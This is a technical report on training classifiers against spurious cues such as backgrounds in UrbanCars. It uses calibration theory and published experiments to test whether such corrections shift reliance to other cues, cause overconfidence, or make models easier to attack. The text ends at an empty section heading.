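# Overconfidence after training against a spurious feature, and whether uncertainty protects against adversarial input

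## The two arguments and the terms they use

A spurious cue is a property of an input that correlates with the right answer in a model's training data but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers have proposed many methods for training a model to rely less on such cues. They have mostly studied whether the corrected model is more accurate when conditions change, but it may also become easier or harder for an adversary to fool, and two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about which.

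An image classifier illustrates the two arguments. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car at the centre, a background behind it and a second object to its right. The classifier must classify each car as urban, such as a sedan or hatchback, or country, such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds are places such as alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds are forest and field roads. Urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses. The background matches the car type in 95% of the training images, and so, independently, does the object. Both match in 90.25% of the images and neither does in only 0.25%, so a classifier can score very well in training while making little use of the car.

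What this report calls the displacement argument starts with a developer who notices that the classifier judges cars by the background and trains it hard against that cue. The correction hasn't taught the classifier to use the car itself. The object beside the car still indicates the right answer 95% of the time, so the classifier may come to rely on it, and with too much confidence. An adversary then only needs to put a cow beside a sedan to make the classifier answer "country" with near certainty.

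The hedging argument reaches the opposite conclusion. The corrected classifier has lost a cue that was usually right, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures and becomes less confident, giving 70%, say, where it used to give 99%. It may also rely partly on the car, partly on the object and partly on what remains of the background. A cow beside a sedan then shifts the answer less, and if the answer does flip, whoever receives it can tell from the low probability that it may be wrong.

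The two arguments draw on separate lines of research on shortcuts, calibration and adversarial examples, each with its own vocabulary. No well-known text contrasts the two arguments.

### Cues and reliance

A cue, or feature, is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the label. A core cue stays linked to the label when conditions change. In UrbanCars, the car's shape is the core cue, while the background and the object are spurious cues.

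Which cues are core depends on the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of the field, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify the bird by its own features, but a relevant one if the aim is to classify it by habitat. They also distinguish spurious correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do appear on water more often) from those that come from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Many writers call any spurious cue a shortcut, but Steinmann and colleagues use that word only when a model actually bases its decisions on the cue.

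The definition has to change slightly for language models, because much of their training has no fixed label. Instead, a reward model trained on human preferences scores each response, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature of a response spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. Length is the standard example, though an awkward one, because an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more of what the user needs.

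Reliance is how much the output changes when one cue changes and the rest stays the same. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) measures it on UrbanCars by comparing images that differ only in the background, with the same car and object in the same positions. Lamparth and colleagues use a statistical substitute, fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the features and taking the weight on each feature as the reliance on it. That weight depends on the responses used for the fit as well as on the reward model, so reliance on length can be zero on a test set and reappear on the responses that a trained model later produces.

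To regularise against a cue is to change the training data, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) or the reward so that the model uses that cue less. There are five main ways:

- Developers can delete the cue or randomise it, for instance by pasting each car onto a random background.
- They can penalise the model's sensitivity to the cue, as in the attribution priors that *What is Missing?* (2026) describes, which hold down the contribution of the spurious area of an image to the output.
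- They can reweight or resample the examples, so that sedans on forest roads count for more.
- They can train the model beside a second one that uses mainly the unwanted cue, and give extra weight to the examples that the second model gets wrong.
- In reward-based training they can subtract a penalty, such as a fixed amount for every hundred tokens (the word fragments in which language models write).

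All five target a named cue. Weight decay, the most familiar kind of regularisation, shrinks a network's weights in general without targeting any cue, so evidence about it does not automatically apply to these five.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. A language model can also have a stated confidence, which is the certainty expressed in words in its output and may not match that probability.

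Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition that, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, then, 80 should be right. No finite sample can test this for every value of p, so they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

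ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number that fall in bin Bₘ, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. In an invented example, the car classifier makes 100 predictions. With two classes, its confidence in the chosen answer is always at least 0.5, so three bins of equal width can cover the range from 0.5 to 1.

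| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.115. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, although the classifier is right more often than its confidence implies in the lowest bin and less often in the other two. A high ECE alone therefore does not show that a model is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Over all 100 predictions, this classifier's overconfidence is 0.825 − 0.75 = 0.075.

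Both quantities also depend on the set of inputs, so a claim of overconfidence means little unless the inputs are specified. For example, a classifier that uses only the background and always gives its answer 95% confidence would be right 95% of the time on pictures like the training images, and its ECE would be zero. In the UrbanCars test set, the background matches the car in half the pictures. The same classifier would be right 50% of the time there, still at 95% confidence, and its ECE would be 0.45.

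Hedging can mean two things, and much of the disagreement depends on which one is meant. A model hedges in the output when it gives less extreme probabilities, and it hedges across cues when it draws on several cues so that no single one determines the answer. A model can do either without the other. Temperature scaling, for example, can make the probabilities less extreme without changing which cues the model uses. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number that developers choose on held-out data. This can turn 99% into 80%, but, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, it doesn't change accuracy, because the class with the highest score stays the same.

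### Adversarial inputs and robust accuracy

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, to make a model err. The usual formal version, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains for general readers, sets the developer against an attacker:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker picks a change δ to the input x, of size at most ε, that makes the loss L as large as possible. The developer picks the model's parameters θ to keep that worst-case loss small. Adversarial training does this by training on attacked inputs. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes it as the reference defence.

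On UrbanCars, a model can withstand an attacker under one set of limits and fail against an attacker under another. An attacker who may change every pixel by only a barely visible amount cannot paste in a cow, while one who may replace the object doesn't need to change the car.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limits. It is an upper bound, since a better attack could only lower it. Researchers therefore put most trust in adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Under a weaker attack, a model can look robust because of gradient masking, where the defence hides the signal that the attack follows to find errors but leaves the errors in place.

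Robust accuracy does not measure confidence. That is fine for a system that must always answer, but some systems can abstain, which means declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold. In those systems, a wrong answer at 55% confidence may be withheld and do no harm, while one at 99% gets through. Abstaining also gives an attacker a second target, the system's uncertainty estimates. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* treats attacks on these estimates as a separate threat from attacks on answers, and one with far less work on defences.

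### Five claims

The displacement argument consists of claims 1 to 3 below, and the hedging argument of claims 4 and 5.

1. Training against one cue moves a model's reliance to another cue.
2. The model's confidence in that other cue becomes too high.
3. The excess reliance and confidence make the model easier to attack.
4. Less accurate models hedge.
5. Hedging resists attack.

Claim 1 has the most explicit support in print. Li and colleagues state in their subtitle that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others, and they report that many correction methods do this on UrbanCars. Steinmann and colleagues list this among the field's open problems and add that the replacement may be a shortcut nobody has identified. Lamparth and colleagues similarly argue that removing a feature from the reward leaves the pressure to exploit other features in place.

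*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) complicates the question of what counts as movement. It analyses a simple linear model and proves that, under logistic regression with unlimited data, randomising one cue leaves the weights on the others unchanged. Accuracy can still fall for some inputs. In a picture of a sedan in an alley with a cow beside it, the alley helped to outweigh the cow before the correction but no longer does afterwards, a loss that Alavi calls losing "accidental support". So a classifier may do worse on pictures with a misleading object even though its weight on that object has not grown. An adversary who adds such an object gets much the same result as if the weight had grown, but the cause and the remedy are different.

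Claim 2 does not follow from claim 1. A classifier that has switched to relying entirely on the object can be 95% confident and 95% right under training conditions. It is overconfident once objects stop matching cars, but the uncorrected classifier was also overconfident once backgrounds stopped matching them. Overconfidence can be attributed to the correction only if the corrected model is more overconfident than the uncorrected one on the same inputs. Lamparth and colleagues made a comparison of this sort in a language model. Training with a length penalty raised the model's stated confidence while its accuracy on open-ended questions fell, and neither happened in training without the penalty.

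Claim 3 is the least developed. Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on pictures with unusual combinations of cues, but no attacker searched for the worst combination. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the nearest thing to an attacker is the training process, which searches for responses that score well. The inference also has a gap, because how easily an attack succeeds depends on how much the input must change to flip the answer, and confidence is at best an indirect guide to that. For example, multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes it far more confident without changing any of its answers.

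The usual evidence for claim 4 is Guo and colleagues' comparison of two image classifiers, an old five-layer network and a modern 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. They also found that adding more weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best, which produced a less accurate but better calibrated model with the same architecture. They did not claim to have shown causation, and their paper is from 2017, which is old for this field.

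*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) contains an early statement of claim 5 in its discussion of radial basis function (RBF) networks, simple models whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Under attack, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of handwritten digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. (Confidence can fall this low because the network can give all ten digits low scores at once.) *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) built on the idea by adding a rejection threshold, and reported resistance to several attacks with a small loss of accuracy.

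Whether the 2014 result supports claim 5 depends on what "resisting an attack" means. The shallow network had poor robust accuracy, with fewer than half its answers right. It did well when it could abstain below a confidence threshold, at least against an attacker who tried to change its answers but not to raise its confidence.

The two arguments conflict most directly when a corrected model has lost accuracy. This is common because a spurious cue often carries real information under training conditions. Under claim 4 this model should hedge, but under claim 2 it should be overconfident. In the length-penalty experiment, the language model became both less accurate and more confident, so claim 4 cannot hold for every way of making a model less accurate.

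## How a penalty on one cue changes the weight on the others

A model with only two cues is simple enough to check the displacement argument's first two claims, about reliance and confidence, by exact calculation.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Cue a equals the label in 95% of cases, and cue b in 90%. The cues are independent given the label, so b is equally likely to be wrong whether or not a is wrong. In the car example, if the classifier cannot see the car, a could be the background and b the object.

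Logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, gives each cue a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of +1 = w_a × a + w_b × b

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so log-odds of 0 mean 50% and log-odds of 2.20 mean 90%. Bayes' rule gives the correct weights. When a is +1, the label is 19 times as likely to be +1 as −1, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Cue b contributes a factor of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Independent factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the weights are ln 19 = 2.94 for a and ln 9 = 2.20 for b. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) adds log-odds in the same way to combine a prediction from stable cues with one from unstable cues.

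With unlimited data, training finds these weights. Logistic regression minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites the classical result that the true weights minimise the expected log loss when the data follow a logistic model.

### Dropping one of two independent cues

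The two cues agree on 86% of inputs. The odds for their shared answer are then 19 × 9 = 171 to 1, so the model is 99.4% confident. On the other 14%, the odds favour a's answer by 19 to 9, so the model chooses it with 67.9% confidence. Cue b therefore affects the model's confidence but never its answer. The model is right 95% of the time, and its average confidence is also 95%.

Now the developer removes cue a. The odds from b alone are still 9 to 1, so its weight stays at 2.20, which agrees with Alavi's proof about randomising a cue. The model is less accurate than before, but it is still calibrated because it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time.

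The model's probabilities nevertheless depend more on b after the correction. Before the correction, reversing b while a stayed at +1 lowered the probability of +1 from 99.4% to 67.9%. Afterwards, reversing b lowered it from 90% to 10%, which changed the model's answer. Claim 1 is therefore true here of the outputs but not of the weights.

The effect on confidence depends on which cue later fails. In the table below, a cue that "fails" matches the label only half the time, at random.

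| After training | Both cues: confidence | Both cues: share right | b alone: confidence | b alone: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 95.0% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| a fails | 83.6% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| b fails | 83.6% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Both fail | 83.6% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

If a fails, as the developer presumably feared, the correction removes an overconfidence of 0.34. If b fails, the corrected model is overconfident by 0.40, whereas the uncorrected model would have been underconfident. If both fail, the corrected model is slightly worse, with an overconfidence of 0.40 against the uncorrected model's 0.34. The uncorrected model does better in this case because two random cues conflict half the time, and its confidence drops to 67.9% when they do.

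### When one cue duplicates the other

The result is different if b is an exact copy of a in the training data, so both are right on the same 95% of examples. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the output. Any pair that adds up to 2.94 fits the data equally well, so a penalty can determine how the weight is divided between them.

A light L2 penalty, which is what weight decay applies, adds λ(w_a² + w_b²) to the loss. For a fixed sum of the weights, this penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so each cue gets 1.47. The penalty also shrinks the sum, but only slightly when λ is small. If the two cues later conflict, the log-odds are 1.47 − 1.47 = 0 and the model gives each answer 50%.

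A developer who targets a penalises it more heavily than b. With separate penalties λ_a and λ_b, the weights divide in inverse proportion to the penalties:

w_a / w_b = λ_b / λ_a

If the penalty on a is nine times the penalty on b, the weights are 0.29 on a and 2.65 on b, and the model is 91% confident in the answer b indicates when the cues conflict. As the ratio grows, the weight on b approaches the full 2.94, and the model's confidence in whichever answer b indicates approaches 95%. If b has no penalty, even a light penalty on a eventually moves all the weight to b, because increasing the weight on b adds no penalty.

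On inputs like the training data, the split model and the concentrated model give identical outputs. Both are 95% confident and 95% right, so a test on such inputs cannot reveal that the weight has moved. The models differ when the cues stop duplicating each other. Suppose b becomes random while a stays reliable. The split model is 95% confident and 95% right on the half of inputs where the cues still agree, and 50% confident and 50% right on the other half. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 72.5%, so it remains calibrated. The concentrated model is 95% confident but only 50% right. If both cues become random, the split model is overconfident by 22.5 percentage points and the concentrated model by 45. The concentrated model is also easier to attack, because altering b alone is enough to control its answer.

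The correction still helps if cue a is the one that fails, because the concentrated model stays 95% accurate while the split model falls to 72.5%. If b is a core cue, the developer wants the weight to move to b.

Many pairs of cues share some of their errors but not all. Suppose that a and b each match the label 95% of the time, and that b is wrong on half of the inputs where a is wrong. Both are then right on 92.5% of inputs and both wrong on 2.5%, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 37 to 1. Each cue gets a weight of half of ln 37, or 1.81. After the developer removes a, the weight on b rises to 2.94. In this model, then, removing one cue shifts weight to the other when the two tend to be wrong together, because they provide some of the same information.

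UrbanCars is a useful test of this idea because its background and object are independent given the type of car. In a logistic model with unlimited data and only those two cues, removing the background should not change the object's weight. If a trained network relied more on the object after the background was removed, that would need another explanation, such as limited data, the way the network learns, or the loss of accidental support that Alavi describes.

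### What makes the remaining cue overconfident

In both examples the corrected model stays calibrated on inputs like the training data, so removing a cue does not by itself make a model overconfident. Overconfidence also requires a shift in the remaining cue, too little data, or a loss that no longer trains the model to predict accurate probabilities.

The weight on the remaining cue, b, reflects how reliable b was in training, and it stays the same if b's reliability later changes. In the example with independent cues, the corrected model always has 90% confidence. If b now matches the label with probability r, the model's overconfidence is 0.90 − r. This is 0.20 when b is right 70% of the time, 0.40 when b is random, and 0.90 when an adversary sets b against the label on every input. The correction removes the other cue, which could have lowered the model's confidence, but it does not cause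 the change in b's reliability.

A small sample can make a cue look more reliable than it is. A cue that is right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of matching every label in 20 training examples. If it does, each increase in its weight lowers the log loss, so no finite weight minimises the loss and the model's confidence approaches 100%. Guo and colleagues proposed that the same process occurs in large networks.

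Bai and colleagues prove that overconfidence remains even with much more data than features. They study logistic regression without a penalty, on data that really do follow a logistic model with normally distributed inputs. They let the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together, with d/n small. For every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1, the true probability is then lower than p by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. Their expression for the gap shows where it comes from:

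gap at p = p − E[ σ( m × σ⁻¹(p) + sin φ × ‖w*‖ × Z ) ], with m = cos φ × ‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖

Here w* is the vector of true weights, ŵ is the vector of fitted weights, φ is the angle between them, and Z is a standard normal variable. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and σ⁻¹ does the reverse. With a perfect fit, φ is 0 and m is 1, so the gap is p − p = 0. With limited data, errors in the length and direction of ŵ bring m below 1, which pulls the true probability towards 50% while the model still outputs p. The random term containing Z pulls the true probability further towards 50%.

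In simulations with 100 features, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size they tried, from 400 to 10,000 examples, and it grew with fewer examples. The result depends on the logistic curve: they also constructed a different curve for which the fitted model is underconfident, though only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

Ordinary weight decay can counteract this kind of overconfidence. Bai and colleagues note that an L2 penalty generally reduces the gap if it shortens ŵ without turning it too far from w*. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) also finds that the unpenalised logistic classifier is overconfident on average. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) cites later theory in which a well-chosen penalty reduces this overconfidence.

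A penalty on a single cue offers less protection, and some corrections reduce the amount of data. A developer who balances UrbanCars by discarding pictures would keep the 5% in which the background does not match the car and an equal number in which it does, or a tenth of the total. If the gap grew in proportion to d/n in such a classifier, it would become about ten times as large. The theorem does not cover neural networks, so this is only a rough indication.

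Training with log loss favors calibrated confidence, but training with a different objective can favor overconfidence. Suppose a model uses only b, which is wrong one time in ten, and has confidence q in b's answer. Its expected log loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. If training instead gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and the model picks b's answer with probability q, the expected reward is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, which is highest at q = 1. Training then pushes the model to certainty about b's answer, even without any shift or shortage of data.

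Changes to the loss can also lower confidence. A penalty that halves b's weight, from 2.20 to 1.10, leaves the model 75% confident in a cue that is right 90% of the time.

### Khani and Liang's result for linear regression

The logistic examples assumed that the model either had unlimited data or needed a penalty to divide the weight. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study models with more features than training examples, so many different sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm solution, because earlier work had found that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards such solutions.

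Their setting is favourable to removing spurious cues. A list of core features z determines the target exactly, through y = θ*ᵀz, where θ* is the list of true weights. Each spurious cue is also an exact function of the core features, sᵢ = βᵢ*ᵀz, so it adds no information. The model gives weights θ to the core features and wᵢ to the spurious cues:

minimise ‖θ‖² + Σ wᵢ², subject to a perfect fit on the training data

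Let Π be the projection onto the directions in which the training examples vary, which Khani and Liang call the seen directions. Once the spurious weights are fixed, the core weights only have to fit what remains of the target, and the smallest ones that do so are θ = Π(θ* − Σ wⱼβⱼ*). Substituting this into the sum gives a function of the spurious weights alone:

‖Π(θ* − Σ wⱼβⱼ*)‖² + Σ wⱼ²

Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives their Proposition 3:

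wᵢ = (θ*ᵀΠβᵢ* − Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ βᵢ*ᵀΠβⱼ*) / (1 + βᵢ*ᵀΠβᵢ*)

The first term in the numerator measures how well cue i tracks the target in the seen directions. The sum is subtracted from it and represents what the other spurious cues contribute, to the extent they overlap with cue i. Removing a cue deletes its term from the sum. If two cues have positive weights and overlap positively in the seen directions, removing one therefore raises the weight on the other. The weight stays the same if they do not overlap there. Duplicate and independent cues in the logistic model follow the same pattern.

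Khani and Liang illustrate this with three core features and two spurious cues:

- The true weights are θ* = [2, 2, 2].
- The first spurious cue has β₁* = [1, −3, 0], and the second has β₂* = [1, 0, −3].
- The only training example is z = [1, 0, 0], so s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 and y = 2.

Only the first core feature varies in the training data, so Π keeps the first entry of each list and sets the others to zero. Then θ*ᵀΠβ₁* = 2, and the two cues overlap by 1. With both cues present, Proposition 3 gives w₁ = (2 − w₂)/2 and w₂ = (2 − w₁)/2, so each weight is 2/3. The first core feature also gets 2/3, and the three weights add up to 2. Without s₂, w₁ = 2/2 = 1, and the core feature also gets 1. If the model could use neither spurious cue, the core feature would need a weight of 2.

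The model uses the cues, even though they add no new information, because using them lowers the sum of squares from 4 with no spurious cue to 2 with one and 4/3 with both.

Removing s₂ makes some predictions worse and others better. For z = [0, 1, 0], the true target is 2, but s₁ is −3, so the prediction falls from −2 to −3. For z = [0, 0, 1], the target is also 2, and the prediction improves from −2 to 0 because the misleading cue, s₂, is gone. The correction could therefore look like a failure or a success, depending on which type of input dominates the test set.

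Balancing the data does not guarantee that a cue gets zero weight either. Another of their examples has two training inputs, with targets 1 and 0, and the spurious cue equals 1 in both, so it contains no information about the target. The minimum-norm model still gives the cue a weight of 1/3, because this reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 2/3.

The penalty makes the model rely more on s₁, so changing s₁ by one unit now changes the prediction by 1 instead of 2/3. Overconfidence does not apply to this model, because it predicts a number under squared error and outputs no probability. The result supports claim 1 for cues that overlap, but it is not evidence for or against claim 2.

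A Stanford AI Lab post about Khani and Liang's paper attributes the loss of accuracy after removing the spurious cue to a lack of training data, and Khani and Liang found that the accuracy gap between models with and without the cue narrowed as they added examples. But under Proposition 3, the model still gives the cue some weight when the data cover every direction, because spreading weight across cues lowers the sum of squared weights. More data can therefore restore accuracy on ordinary inputs while leaving the model sensitive to someone who alters only the cue. Khani and Liang also tested the theory's prediction about other cues on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the results agreed with it.

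### When the penalty also suppresses core cues

So far the penalty has applied only to its intended target, but in practice a developer may not know which of a network's internal features are spurious. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse this problem in a linear model with three kinds of input: causes of the label that the developer has identified, causes that nobody has identified, and shortcuts. The developer can exempt the identified causes from the penalty but has to penalise the unidentified causes and shortcuts together.

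Under an L2 penalty of strength λ with n training examples, their derivation implies that the weight along each principal direction of the penalised features shrinks by this factor:

Λ / (Λ + nλ)

Λ measures how much the data vary in that direction after subtracting what the known causes explain. The penalty shrinks directions with little remaining variation the most. The factor does not depend on whether a direction belongs to a shortcut or a real cause, so the penalty suppresses both.

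An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues conclude that it never does. The weight on one cue can combine several directions, which the penalty shrinks by different amounts. Suppose a core cue determines the target exactly, and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with that cue. Without a penalty, the core cue has a weight of 1 and the shortcut has a weight of 0. With a modest equal penalty (λ = 0.1 on standardised cues), the core cue's weight falls to 0.81 and the shortcut's rises to 0.14. In Hong and colleagues' own synthetic experiments, L2 similarly increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut was correlated with unlabelled causes.

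An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it is the same for every split of weight between exact duplicates, provided the weights have the same sign. It therefore does not stop all the weight from going to the shortcut, and it can even favour the shortcut. In one of the synthetic datasets, the shortcut combined two unlabelled causes in the same proportions as the target did. One weight on the shortcut could replace the two weights on the causes with a smaller total penalty, and the L1 model put all of that weight on the shortcut.

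The effect of the L2 penalty depended on the correlation between the shortcut and the unlabelled cause. Hong and colleagues varied this correlation in the training data and made the shortcut uninformative in the test data. With almost no correlation, the penalty reduced the test error from 0.76 to 0.0001. At a correlation of about 0.15, the error was slightly higher with the penalty (0.60) than without it (0.55). At 0.41, the error was 1.48 with the penalty and 0.24 without it.

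A penalty on the shortcut alone avoided this, with a test error of 0.0002 even at the highest correlation. The researchers set that penalty by hand, knowing which input was the shortcut, so the result shows what a correctly targeted penalty can do when the model also has access to the real causes. It gives little evidence about whether a developer would find the right target.

The strength of the penalty also mattered on real text. Hong and colleagues used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to train models to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. They selected the training pairs so that negation words such as "not" went with contradiction, and reversed this in the test set. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on this shortcut but also made predictions worse. Across their experiments, the shortcut remained when the penalty was too weak,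 and too strong a penalty removed both the shortcut and the model's ability to predict. On coloured handwritten digits, by contrast, raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model separates two classes, by nearly 0.9. Hong and colleagues suggest that the known causes were sufficient for the digits but not for the text.

These experiments measured prediction error and weights, not calibration, so they do not show how over-regularisation affects confidence. The logistic model becomes underconfident if the penalty weakens every cue, as it did when b's weight was halved. But if the penalty misses one spurious cue, that cue can determine every answer, and the model will be overconfident as soon as the cue becomes less reliable than it was in training.

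## Experiments on whether reliance moves to another cue

In the logistic model, removing one of the two spurious cues in UrbanCars leaves the weight on the other unchanged. Li and colleagues trained image networks on UrbanCars and found that correcting for one cue usually increased the errors caused by the other. Some of this increase reflects greater reliance on the remaining cue, but much of it comes from losing a cue that used to offset it.

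### Correcting for one cue in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and tested it on images in which each cue matched the car half the time. Their reference point is in-distribution accuracy, which weights the four combinations of matching and misleading cues by their frequency in the training data. They then measured how far accuracy fell below this level on three kinds of image:

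- The background gap is the drop when only the background is misleading.
- The object gap is the drop when only the object is misleading.
- The joint gap is the drop when both are misleading.

Standard training gave an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, a background gap of 15.3 points and an object gap of 11.2 points. The joint gap was 69.2 points, so the network was right only 28.4% of the time when both cues were misleading, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

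They then tried four correction methods that need cue labels, but supplied labels for only one of the two cues. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to whichever group of training examples has the highest loss. Domain-independent training fits a separate output layer for each value of the labelled cue. Subsampling discards images until the groups are the same size, and last-layer retraining refits only the network's final layer on balanced data. A negative gap in the table means accuracy was above the in-distribution level.

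| Labels supplied | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | Subsampling | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | Standard training | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
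| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

(The results for standard training vary slightly because the researchers used the available labels to decide when to stop training.)

In all eight corrected runs, the gap for the labelled cue shrank and the gap for the other cue grew. The joint gap also shrank every time, so correction helped on the images where standard training did worst. It did not always raise average accuracy. If all four combinations of cues are equally common, group DRO with background labels is right about 75% of the time, the same as standard training.

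Whether the network corrected with group DRO is easier to fool than the standard network depends on what an adversary can change. If the adversary starts with a picture in which both cues match the car and can replace only the object, the group DRO network would be right about 69% of the time and the standard network about 87%, judging by the group accuracies. If the adversary can also replace the background, the group DRO network would be right about 40% of the time and the standard network about 29%. These estimates are rough because nobody searched for the most misleading object or background.

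### How much of the larger gap is added reliance

The object gap is measured only on images whose background matches the car, so the loss of accidental support that Alavi describes can be enough to increase it.

A fairer measure of reliance on the object, which can be calculated from the published gaps, also includes images with a misleading background. With standard training, accuracy when the object matches is about 99% with a matching background and 83% with a misleading one, an average of 91%. When the object is misleading, the figures are 87% and 29%, an average of 58%. A misleading object therefore lowers accuracy by about 33 points on average. The table gives this average effect for the cue that had no labels.

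| Method | Effect of the object | Effect of the background (object labels supplied) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33 | 37 |
| Group DRO | 40 | 44 |
| Domain-independent | 28 | 38 |
| Subsampling | 38 | 64 |
| Last-layer retraining | 32 | 38 |

On this measure, group DRO increased reliance on the other cue by about 7 points, much less than the rise in the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9 suggests. Domain-independent training with background labels reduced reliance on the object even though it more than doubled the object gap. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance because it misses output changes that leave the answer the same.

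Subsampling with object labels is the clearest case of reliance moving to another cue, in this case the background. The resulting network was right about 96% of the time when the background matched the car and about 32% when it did not, almost regardless of the object. Having less data after subsampling cannot fully explain this, because subsampling by background labels discards just as many images and increased the effect of the object by only 5 points. The background may also be easier to learn. After one pass through the training data, the standard network's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%.

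The smaller joint gaps agree with Alavi's theory. In the linear model, removing more spurious cues never lowers accuracy on the worst combination, although it can lower accuracy on others. In simulations, 98.4% of the drops the theory predicted occurred. When Alavi randomised the cue in half of the training inputs, only 35% of the predicted drops occurred, so a partial correction can hide the effect. Alavi also reports that deep networks showed the predicted pattern on synthetic and real images.

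### Corrections without cue labels

Some methods are designed to infer which examples contain a misleading cue. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a reference model briefly, then gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) also uses a briefly trained reference model. Li and colleagues varied how long they trained the reference model, and this changed which cue the correction reduced reliance on.

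With one pass through the data, the reference model relied mostly on the background. JTT then reduced the background gap from 15.3 points to 8.1, and EIIL reduced it to 4.2, but the object gap rose from 11.2 points to 13.3 with JTT and 24.7 with EIIL. With two passes, the reference model's answers agreed with each cue about 71% of the time. The object gap then fell to 5.3 with JTT and 6.8 with EIIL, while the background gap rose to 23.3 and 21.5. The joint gap shrank in all four runs.

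CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, increased the background gap to 45.0 and the joint gap to 86.5. Cutout and AugMix also widened the joint gap, but by only 1 to 2 points. All three are general augmentation methods that don't target a specific cue, so they are weak evidence about regularising against one.

At the other extreme, Li and colleagues say that CF+F Aug, which trains on images with altered cues, amplifies the background shortcut, because the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0. But CF+F Aug also eliminated the object gap and cut the joint gap from 69.2 to 19.4. Averaged over matching and misleading objects, the background's effect fell from about 37 points to 18.

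### Natural photographs

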